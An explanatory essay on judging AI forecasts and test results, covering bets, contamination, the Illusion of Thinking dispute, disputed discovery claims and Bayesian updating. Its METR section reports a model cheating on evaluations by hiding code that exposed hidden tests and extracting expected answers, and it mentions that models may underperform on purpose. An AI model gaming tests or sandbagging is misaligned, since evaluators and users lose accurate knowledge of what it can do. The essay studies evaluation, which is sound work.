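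GPT-4o's pictures in June 2025 settled the matter, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised for changing the terms to suit the models' limitations, and for announcing his victory and then retracting it without consulting Vitor. They had named a judge for disagreements, but Alexander declared himself the winner before Vitor could disagree.

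It is less clear what the victory showed, because Alexander presented the bet as one about whether AI would "master" composition, but the terms required much less. A model with a 10% chance of getting a scene right on each attempt would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten, and therefore about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better, getting all five right on the first try, but a far less reliable model could have won.

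Marcus objected in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that five prompts can't show a general ability. He accepted that Alexander had won, but thought the claim of mastery went far beyond the bet. The prompts had been public for three years, which created a risk of contamination, meaning that they or close copies of them were in the model's training data. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

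Alexander replied that GPT-4o could handle new prompts about as hard as the old ones, which is a good answer to the worry about contamination. He had also reported that it failed on a more complicated scene. The two men therefore agree about most of what GPT-4o could draw, but not about whether its failures were a matter of degree. To test this, the judge could secretly write prompts that combine two, four, six and eight details, and both men could predict how quickly accuracy will fall as details are added. Marcus offered a new bet that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he would first have to specify how many minutes of searching counts as easy.

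### DeBoer's offer on the economy

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager about AI's effects on the economy. He chose economic terms because he considers them "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas people can keep redefining AGI (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he also complained that commentators accept extreme predictions without asking what AI is doing now.

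Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, American unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. These limits are wide enough that deBoer could still win if unemployment reached 17%, a level the United States last reached in the Great Depression. A comment under Kling's post, evidently by deBoer, says he had trouble setting limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't breach. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

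Despite the wide limits, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave deBoer only a 61% chance of winning, and Kling gave him about 60%. One reason is the condition that no "occupational category" may lose half its jobs. The term could mean one of the roughly two dozen broad groups that American statisticians use, or one of their more than 800 narrow occupations. On the narrow reading, deBoer could lose the bet if translators alone lost half their jobs. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which lists the conditions separately, traders gave this one a 71% chance of holding, lower than several of the others.

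Alexander never took the bet. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a brief summary of an interview with deBoer, Alexander suggested ten years instead of three. DeBoer considered this a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. It would be one if Alexander had predicted an economic upheaval by 2029. But Taylor quotes him as forecasting that AI will be *able* to replace more than half of humans within five years. Companies may take years to use that ability, so someone can believe the forecast and still expect deBoer to win.

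DeBoer's conditions are easier to check than the Marcus–Brundage tasks, but they are weaker evidence about capability. A model could write excellent legal briefs in 2029 while courts and clients still insisted on human lawyers. A win for deBoer would count against predictions of rapid disruption, but Kling, who expects many of the limits to fail within six to eight years, could accept it without changing his mind.

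### Grading dated forecasts

Many people make public forecasts without anyone to bet against. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI progress. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the group had predicted.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

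The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. The group averaged them by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. That is a good reason, but readers would have more confidence in the choice if the group had made it when it published the scenario.

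A similar problem affects the forecast for METR's time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the model, but 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast because readers saw the published curve.

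The group graded the scenario's descriptive passages more loosely, often as "fairly accurate" or "broadly accurate". It had predicted that extreme outbursts by chatbots would stop unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly unprompted, and the group did not decide whether this counted against the prediction. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

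Taylor's review covers forecasts by many people. She graded 12 about 2025, marking one correct and one partly correct. Most of the others overestimated progress, such as Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. But she warns that people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to expect rapid progress, so her sample can't show how well forecasters do in general. Some of the grades also required interpretation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" because she thinks the number of lines is the wrong measure. Amodei hadn't specified a measure, so someone defending his forecast could choose a different one from Taylor's.

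The 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence were too cautious, if anything. In January its author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. Those probabilities imply an expected total of five successes by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August there were three clear or probable successes and two doubtful cases. One doubtful case was the forecast that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. Agents had produced the mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain it well enough to publish. The author decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", which is reasonable as a guide to progress but too generous for settling a bet. Scoring rules are meant to show whether probabilities were well chosen, but ten forecasts are too few for that.

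Even a fairly graded prediction may be only weak evidence for or against the larger belief. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to when that will happen.

### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

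Sceptics often respond to a success by proposing a harder test, and their critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. Alexander argues that whenever people have said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has later done it through better pattern-matching. If someone predicts failure, sees success, and then says the task never required understanding, they have kept their belief only by changing what it predicts.

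The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the sceptics' reply in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI benchmarks*. He says AGI should at least be able to do white-collar work, for which employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages. If models keep passing tests without producing anything like that value, he thinks it makes sense to ask what the tests missed. This is a fair reason to look for a better test, because a second prediction has failed. It is less persuasive if the value is merely late, since companies need time to adopt new technology.

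*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by gus1365199, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos that is close to Popper's rule for auxiliary assumptions. In a progressive research programme, researchers respond to a failed prediction by making new ones, while in a degenerating programme they only explain the failure away. The essay's example of fair revision is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence in 2019 as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. When models did well on the first version, he and his colleagues released a second that tested other parts of that ability, and later a third with interactive games. Each version was another test on which models' results could prove the sceptics wrong.

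This defence justifies making new tests better than it justifies the conclusions people draw from them. If every success leads to another version and no score would ever count as intelligence, the series as a whole rules out nothing. Chollet's critics can reasonably ask which result would make him stop making new versions.

A success can also reveal a requirement that people had taken for granted. The same essay describes a student who made friends online through text alone. When she compared these friends with AI companions, she noticed that she and her friends had always assumed they would meet if they were ever in the same town. She may well be right about those friendships. But anyone can claim to have had a requirement in mind all along, so it helps to check whether they also apply the requirement to people. If she would still call a housebound pen-friend a friend, the ability to meet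 can't be essential to friendship.

Whether someone can fairly dismiss a result also depends on what they would have said about the opposite result. Vitor agreed beforehand that failure on the five prompts would count in his favour, so he couldn't fairly dismiss success on them, and he didn't try to. Marcus says he stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he already thought it was a bad test. He can call it a bad test now without changing his standard, provided he wouldn't have cited failure on the same prompts as evidence for his view.

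Believers in rapid progress move the goalposts too, as Alexander did when he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Ben can change his test without moving the goalposts. If the model gets 45 of the 50 altered questions right, he may decide that they were too similar to the originals. He should first concede that he was wrong to predict 10 correct answers. Then he can write 50 less familiar questions and tell Ada, before anyone tests the model on them, what score would make him give up his belief.

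## Reading a success and reading a failure

Suppose the model gets 45 of Ada and Ben's 50 altered questions right. They had agreed that 35 or more would count for Ada, so Ben should concede. But they both assumed that the questions had never been online, that nobody corrected the model's answers, and that Ada reported her first run rather than the best of five. If any of this is false, the score may not show that the model has a general procedure. Reading a score of 10 as a failure would also require assumptions, for instance that the answer key was right and that the model had room to finish its working.

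As Duhem and Quine warned, anyone can protect a belief by blaming an assumption like these, and sometimes the assumption is in fact wrong. The assumptions most likely to be at fault are different for a success and for a failure.

### Checking a success

| Question | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model seen the answer? | It recalled a solution from its training data | Compare its scores on old items and on items written after its training ended |
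| How much did people help? | The prompts contained the main idea | Read every prompt and the whole transcript |
| Did it do the task or get round it? | It found the answer key or fooled the scoring program | Read the logs and repeat the test with the loophole closed |
| How many attempts were there? | Someone reported the best of many | Count every run, including the failures |

Contamination can raise a score a good deal without anyone noticing. Suppose 40 of 100 test items were in a model's training data, and the model gets 38 of those and 36 of the other 60 right. It scores 74%, but it solves only 60% of the problems that are new to it. A translation of a problem or a forum thread about its solution can help as much as an exact copy, and is harder to find.

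*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on two years of AIME, the American school competition. The models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better in 2025. This suggests that the models may have trained on the 2024 problems, but it doesn't prove it, because the 2025 problems may have been harder for models in some way that doesn't affect people.

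### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

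| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The same outputs can give different success rates depending on how the tester counts cheating. If a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when the tester discards the tasks it cheated on, and 70% when cheating counts as success.

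How to count cheating depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure, because she doesn't get the software. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its abilities. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability would exclude these attempts, since the model wasn't trying to do the task as set. When METR excluded such attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for measuring how well the model gets round restrictions.

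METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Claims of new science

A claim that a model has made a scientific discovery raises most of the questions in the table. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that recent claims of this kind fail Popper's test because nobody can refute them. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether the finding is new or already appeared there, perhaps in another language. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Scientists rarely publish the transcript, which would show how much they contributed.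 They also seldom report failed attempts or estimate what they could have achieved with the same resources but no AI.

Mossel overstates his case in one respect. Popper required only that some conceivable observation could contradict a claim. An older notebook with the same finding would contradict "Nobody had found this before the model did". Private data and missing transcripts make the claim hard to check, which is a serious but different problem.

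Mossel wants researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model and the full transcript. Few companies would agree to this, and nobody asks human discoverers to list everything they have read. A company could do much of what he wants by giving an independent examiner access to the transcripts, a frozen copy of the model and a tool for searching the training data.

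### Anthropic's enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents took part in the search and that nobody yet knows what the system does.

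The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to look for more in databases of billions of gene sequences. The agents wrote their own search software and found candidates in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. Each candidate lay close to an array of genes for RNA molecules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise the array and an additional protein.

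Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied these systems for four years. They hadn't published their work but had used Claude while doing it. Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the systems, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

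If Anthropic's claim is that nobody had recognised the array before, the evidence counts strongly against it. Mestre says his group recognised it more than a year earlier, and reporters saw messages and figures documenting his research. Another biologist told them that many people in the field knew about the systems. If the claim is only that nobody had *published* the finding, it may well be true.

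It is much less clear whether Claude found the array independently. Mestre doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, and he was struck that they picked out the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed. But that experiment recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages, which is what a competent searcher would want, and Mestre concedes that "coincidences happen". Claude could also have learned of some of the enzymes innocently, because a company that Mestre once advised filed a patent covering them in 2023, and patent applications normally become public after about 18 months.

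Anthropic could test this by asking the version of Claude that made the discovery, without internet access, about details that appear only in Mestre's drafts. If Claude knew them, its training data must have included his work in some form. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence of independence, because a model may use something it can't recite. Outsiders can't run this test, which is what worries Mossel.

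Readers also can't tell how much "high-level direction" the agents received, because Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives more detail. It links to the initial prompt and reports the success rate for each of 15 targets, which ranged from 90% to 0%, so readers can see how often the method fails. The enzyme announcement would be easier to judge if it included a similar count of what all 950 agents found.

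### OpenAI's proofs

Mathematics avoids one of these difficulties. In 2026, OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts by one of its models, some with computer-checked proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so readers can confirm the theorem without the transcript or the training data. They still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one.

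But the checker can't show where the idea came from. The Irish Times mentions that after OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution for some time. His remark doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but it would matter a great deal to someone who cited the proof as evidence that models can reason beyond what people have taught them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) cautiously draws roughly that conclusion from OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

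A collection of successes is also weak evidence of reliability. A developer could publish 100 correct proofs whether its model solved all 100 problems it attempted or only 100 of 1,000. Either model can prove hard theorems, but a mathematician should expect very different results from them on a new problem.

### When the test is wrong in both directions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, which a model solves by changing the code to pass certain tests. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

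Its staff reviewed the 138 problems, out of 500 (27.6%), that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), the tests rejected correct solutions. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 problems unsolved. If all 82 faulty problems were among them, the model really failed only about 13.

The model probably did pass some of the faulty tests, though, which suggests the opposite error. If a test rejects other correct solutions, a model that passes it may have seen the official one. OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Bad tests could therefore lower a score while leaked answers raise it, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

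The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which it had picked because models did badly on them. A review of failures can find tests that reject good code, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad code, since models pass those. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" after Epoch's own review. OpenAI recommended using a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

### Checking a failure

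| Question | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Was the item sound? | The problem had no solution, or the answer key was wrong | Have an expert solve it, starting with the items that every model fails |
| Did the model have room to answer? | It hit a limit on length or time | Find the first mistake, and see whether it comes before the limit |
| Did the tester get its best work? | Another prompt, a tool or a larger budget would have helped | Let someone who believes in the model choose the set-up |
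| Is the model out of date? | A newer one succeeds | Repeat the test on the best current model |

All of these except the last rest on a distinction linguists draw between competence, what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, what they actually do on an occasion. A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows English. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines often forget this distinction. When a machine fails where a person succeeds, it may lack the ability, or the test may have kept it from showing the ability. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which humans and machines face similar constraints. For example, it would be unfair to let people use pencil and paper for a long multiplication but make a model answer at once.

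A pupil who has memorised the answers can also perform well without being competent. The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure, so someone who says that a model has a competence it never shows has to name the obstacle, so that others can remove it and test again. Elicitation is the attempt to remove as many obstacles as possible, using prompting, tools, budget and tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Better prompts and tools may not help if a model is underperforming on purpose, which may also happen.

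### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known recent argument over a failure began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

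On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

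Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with Claude Opus. His best point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored every answer as a failure. They later dropped these puzzles from the results, but added that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

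His other main point was that the models had cut their answers short in the Tower of Hanoi. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most models failed before they reached nine. An earlier draft of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, very close to where the models failed, because it assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen then suggested that they stop early by choice. That may explain some failures, but it doesn't by itself explain illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

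Accumulated slips are a better explanation. If a model gets 99.3% of its moves right, and each slip ruins the solution, it will solve the puzzle about 80% of the time with 5 disks, 17% with 8 and 3% with 9. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the study, scored 18% with 8 disks and close to zero with 9. A steady error rate can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It used a version of the task with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as expected from small random errors.

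Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of this idea by setting DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most likely token every time, which removes chance from its answers. It still failed at eight disks, so random choice of tokens wasn't the cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. They also put the correct method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. They saw this as further evidence of a deep limitation. But if the models had been unable to find the method, giving it to them should have helped, so the result suggests that they could already find it but couldn't follow it for 255 moves without a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit this explanation less well, because it went wrong earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100). At a constant error rate, about 30% of runs would go wrong in the first 50 moves, so chance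 could explain this in a few runs but not in a large number.

River Crossing was stronger evidence for the original conclusion, because a model that gets 99.3% of its moves right should complete 11 moves 93% of the time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out the unsolvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with the small puzzles that the other models had failed. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though a bigger boat makes the puzzle much easier. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work. The failure at three pairs was therefore limited to certain models in early 2025 and did not hold for reasoning models in general.

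Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks. This counts against the claim that output limits caused the failures, and it is what we would expect if slips accumulated.

If slips are the problem, catching them should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into tiny steps and completes more than a million of them without a mistake, enough for 20 disks. This refutes the claim that no system built on a language model could do this, but not the narrower claim that a model can't do it alone and in one go. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and still reports a sharp collapse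 on long Tower of Hanoi problems.

Other failures have not lasted. GPT-4 failed nearly all the Blocksworld problems with disguised wording, but Gemini 3.0 Pro maintains high performance on such problems, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026).

### Tools and missing steps

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. They compared a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, and asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

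Koplow and colleagues have evidence against the prediction which that question implies. They asked models to find the many terms of a hidden formula, one at a time. Each example in the data mixed the effect of the next term with the effects of all the earlier ones, which the models knew, so the models had to calculate the known effects and cancel them out. As the number of earlier terms grew, the models' chance of finding the next one collapsed. When the models could write and run code, it did not collapse, even for small models. The models had the same information in both cases, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

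Results with and without tools are both useful, but for different questions. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can keep track of a long calculation unaided should take the tools away. A company deciding whether the model can do its accounts should leave them in, because the accountant it might replace has a computer too.

Sometimes a model fails because it got an earlier step wrong. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, studied this in 12 models that work with images and video. They split ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and supplied the correct answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that require reasoning about what is in a picture, accuracy rose from 41% to 72%, so more than half of the apparent reasoning failures disappeared. On tasks about space and time, almost three quarters of the errors remained, which suggests that the models were actually weak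 at those tasks.

The first finding needs a qualification. When Hu and colleagues supplied *wrong* answers to the earlier steps, ten of the 12 models still did better on the reasoning tasks than with no answers. Part of the improvement must therefore have come from seeing the problem laid out in steps, rather than from removing the models' own mistakes in the earlier steps.

### "We cannot rule it out"

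Developers sometimes announce that they "cannot rule out" that a new model has a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack alone. They mean that their tests so far leave a chance too large to ignore, not that the model has the ability or even that it probably does.

Developers have good reasons to put it this way. Even a long run of failures can't prove that a model lacks an ability, and the testers may have missed a prompt or a tool that makes a large difference, as code did for Koplow and colleagues. Needless precautions waste money, which is a smaller harm than the deaths a dangerous model without precautions may cause. The statement can also serve as advertising, because it makes the product sound very powerful.

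A developer that says it can't rule out an ability commits itself to acting as though the ability may be present, for example by restricting access. If it releases the model without safeguards, it either doesn't believe its own statement or doesn't care about the risk. Critics can refute the statement by showing that the developer already has evidence that excludes the ability, but not by pointing out that the model has done no harm. Suppose the attack requires 12 steps, and the model always fails at the ninth, even when experts give it every tool they can think of and the correct results of the first eight. The developer can then rule out the ability, at least for that kind of attack.

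The statement is empty if the developer would make it whatever the tests showed. To make it meaningful, the developer has to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. For example, it might promise to treat the ability as absent if ten specialists, with a month and any tools they like, can't get the model through any of 20 tasks. METR took a bolder position when it wrote that it didn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A demonstration that Sol could automate AI research would prove METR wrong.

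### When an excuse is legitimate

Imre Lakatos made up a story in 1970 about an astronomer who believes in Newton's laws and finds that a planet has strayed from its predicted path. The astronomer assumes that an unknown planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet should be, and asks for a bigger telescope. When the telescope shows no such planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments.

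Each excuse passes Popper's test for an auxiliary assumption, because it predicts something that people can look for. Lakatos also required that some of the new predictions eventually come true. Otherwise, the astronomer is only putting off admitting that something is wrong with his theory.

By this standard, one of Lawsen's two main excuses for the models held up better than the other. If River Crossing scores were low because some puzzles had no solution, a good model should do well on the solvable ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on most of them. If Tower of Hanoi scores were low because the answers were too long, the model should have got past eight disks when it could answer a few moves at a time, but it didn't. Anyone who still blames the length of the answers needs a new prediction. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs,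 which was a fair reply because other people could test it on the next model. That model solved the puzzle, so anyone who still defends the reply needs a new prediction too.

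## Working out how far a result should change a belief

Ben has conceded that stored answers can't explain 45 correct answers out of 50. He now makes the weaker claim that the model relies on familiar solution patterns and will get about half of the questions right when they look unlike the old ones. Ada still thinks the model has a general procedure and will get about 90% of them right. Before testing this, Ben gives Ada's account a 20% chance and his own 80%. They write 20 such questions, and the model answers 17 correctly. The result clearly favours Ada's account, but should Ben raise his 20% to 40%, 70% or 98%?

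### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, answers this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Ben's 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. On Ada's account, each answer has a 0.9 chance of being right and a 0.1 chance of being wrong. On Ben's, both chances are 0.5. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2. If the answers are independent, 17 correct and 3 wrong give a likelihood ratio of 1.8^17 × 0.2^3, or about 175. Ben's odds rise from 0.25 to about 44, which is a probability of about 98%.

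People who start with a different probability can use the same ratio. Someone who gave Ada's account a 1% probability should now give it about 64%, and someone who gave it 80% should now be almost certain. This is a good reason to publish the ratio rather than anyone's final belief.

The figure of 98% holds only if one of the two accounts is right. Under a third account, in which the model gets 80% of such questions right, the chance of exactly 17 correct answers is 21%, compared with 19% under Ada's, so the score barely distinguishes those two. The ratio of 175 is also too high if the 20 questions are five questions in four versions each, because the answers are then not independent.

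### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose Ada and Ben had asked only one question. Ben would have put the probability of a correct answer at 58% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). A correct answer would have raised his belief in Ada's account from 20% to 31%, and a wrong one would have lowered it to about 5%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.58 × 31% + 0.42 × 5%, which is the 20% he started with.

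Before any test, a person's confidence in a belief must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have afterward, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Yudkowsky calls this the conservation of expected evidence. If a result would raise their confidence, its absence must lower it. Alfred Adler told Popper that a thousand cases had confirmed his theory, but those cases shouldn't have raised his confidence, because he could not have named a case that would lower it.

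Seeing a result can raise a belief by much more than not seeing it lowers the belief. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a model can do original mathematics. They think it has a 2% chance of settling a famous conjecture this month if it has this ability, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. A success would raise their belief to about 95%, but a month without one should lower it only to about 49.5%.

### When the test itself is in doubt

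Ben now remembers that he drafted the 20 questions in a shared online document. He thinks there is a 10% chance that they leaked into the model's training data. If they did, his account would also predict 90% success. He averages over the two cases, so the probability of the result on his account becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times its probability on Ada's account. The likelihood ratio falls from 175 to 1/(0.9/175 + 0.1), or about 9.5, and his belief in Ada's account rises only to about 70%.

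| Correct answers | Chance of a leak | Likelihood ratio | Ben's belief in Ada's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0% | 175 | 98% |
| 17 of 20 | 1% | 64 | 94% |
| 17 of 20 | 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 20 of 20 | 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 170 of 200 | 10% | 10 | 71% |

With a 10% chance of a leak, no score can push the ratio above 10, because Ben's account always gives the score at least a tenth of the probability that Ada's does. Another 180 questions from the same document would raise Ben's belief in Ada's account by one percentage point. If she could show that the chance of a leak was only 1%, his belief would rise by 24 points. Doubts about the scoring similarly limit how far a low score can lower a belief. If there is a 10% chance that a faulty scoring program would bring even Ada's model down to half marks, a score of 10 out of 20 can't lower Ben's belief in her account below about 2.4%.

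The result should also raise Ben's overall probability that the questions leaked from 10% to about 35%. If his own account is true, the probability of a leak is about 95%, because a model that relies on familiar patterns would hardly ever get 17 fresh questions right. He can keep his account only if he accepts that the questions almost certainly leaked, which he and Ada can investigate.

The 10% is still Ben's guess. If he had said 50%, his belief would have risen only to 33%. He should choose a figure before he sees the score, for the same reason he and Ada agreed on their terms in advance.

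### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that scientists shouldn't assign probabilities to their hypotheses in this way. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she instead develops Popper's idea of a risky prediction into a standard she calls severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

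The claim that the model gets more than half of such questions right has passed severely, because the test would almost certainly have exposed it if it were false. A model with a true success rate of only 50% would score 17 or more about 0.13% of the time. The claim that the model gets more than 80% right has not passed severely, because a model with a success rate of exactly 80% would score 17 or more about 41% of the time. Mayo's standard therefore requires Ada to state exactly how strong a claim the score supports, which the comparison between 90% and 50% didn't.

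The two approaches agree that Ada must not hide four worse runs, but they give different advice in at least three situations.

A claim that was very improbable to begin with can pass a severe test and still be improbable. A likelihood ratio of 175 raises a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 15%, so a Bayesian would call the claim probably false. Mayo would reply that the failure of most similar claims is not evidence about this one, and that a claim can be well tested without being probable. The Bayesian advice is better for someone screening 1,000 announcements of a breakthrough, because even a good test will let some false ones through. But Mayo's objection is fair when nobody can say where the starting probability came from.

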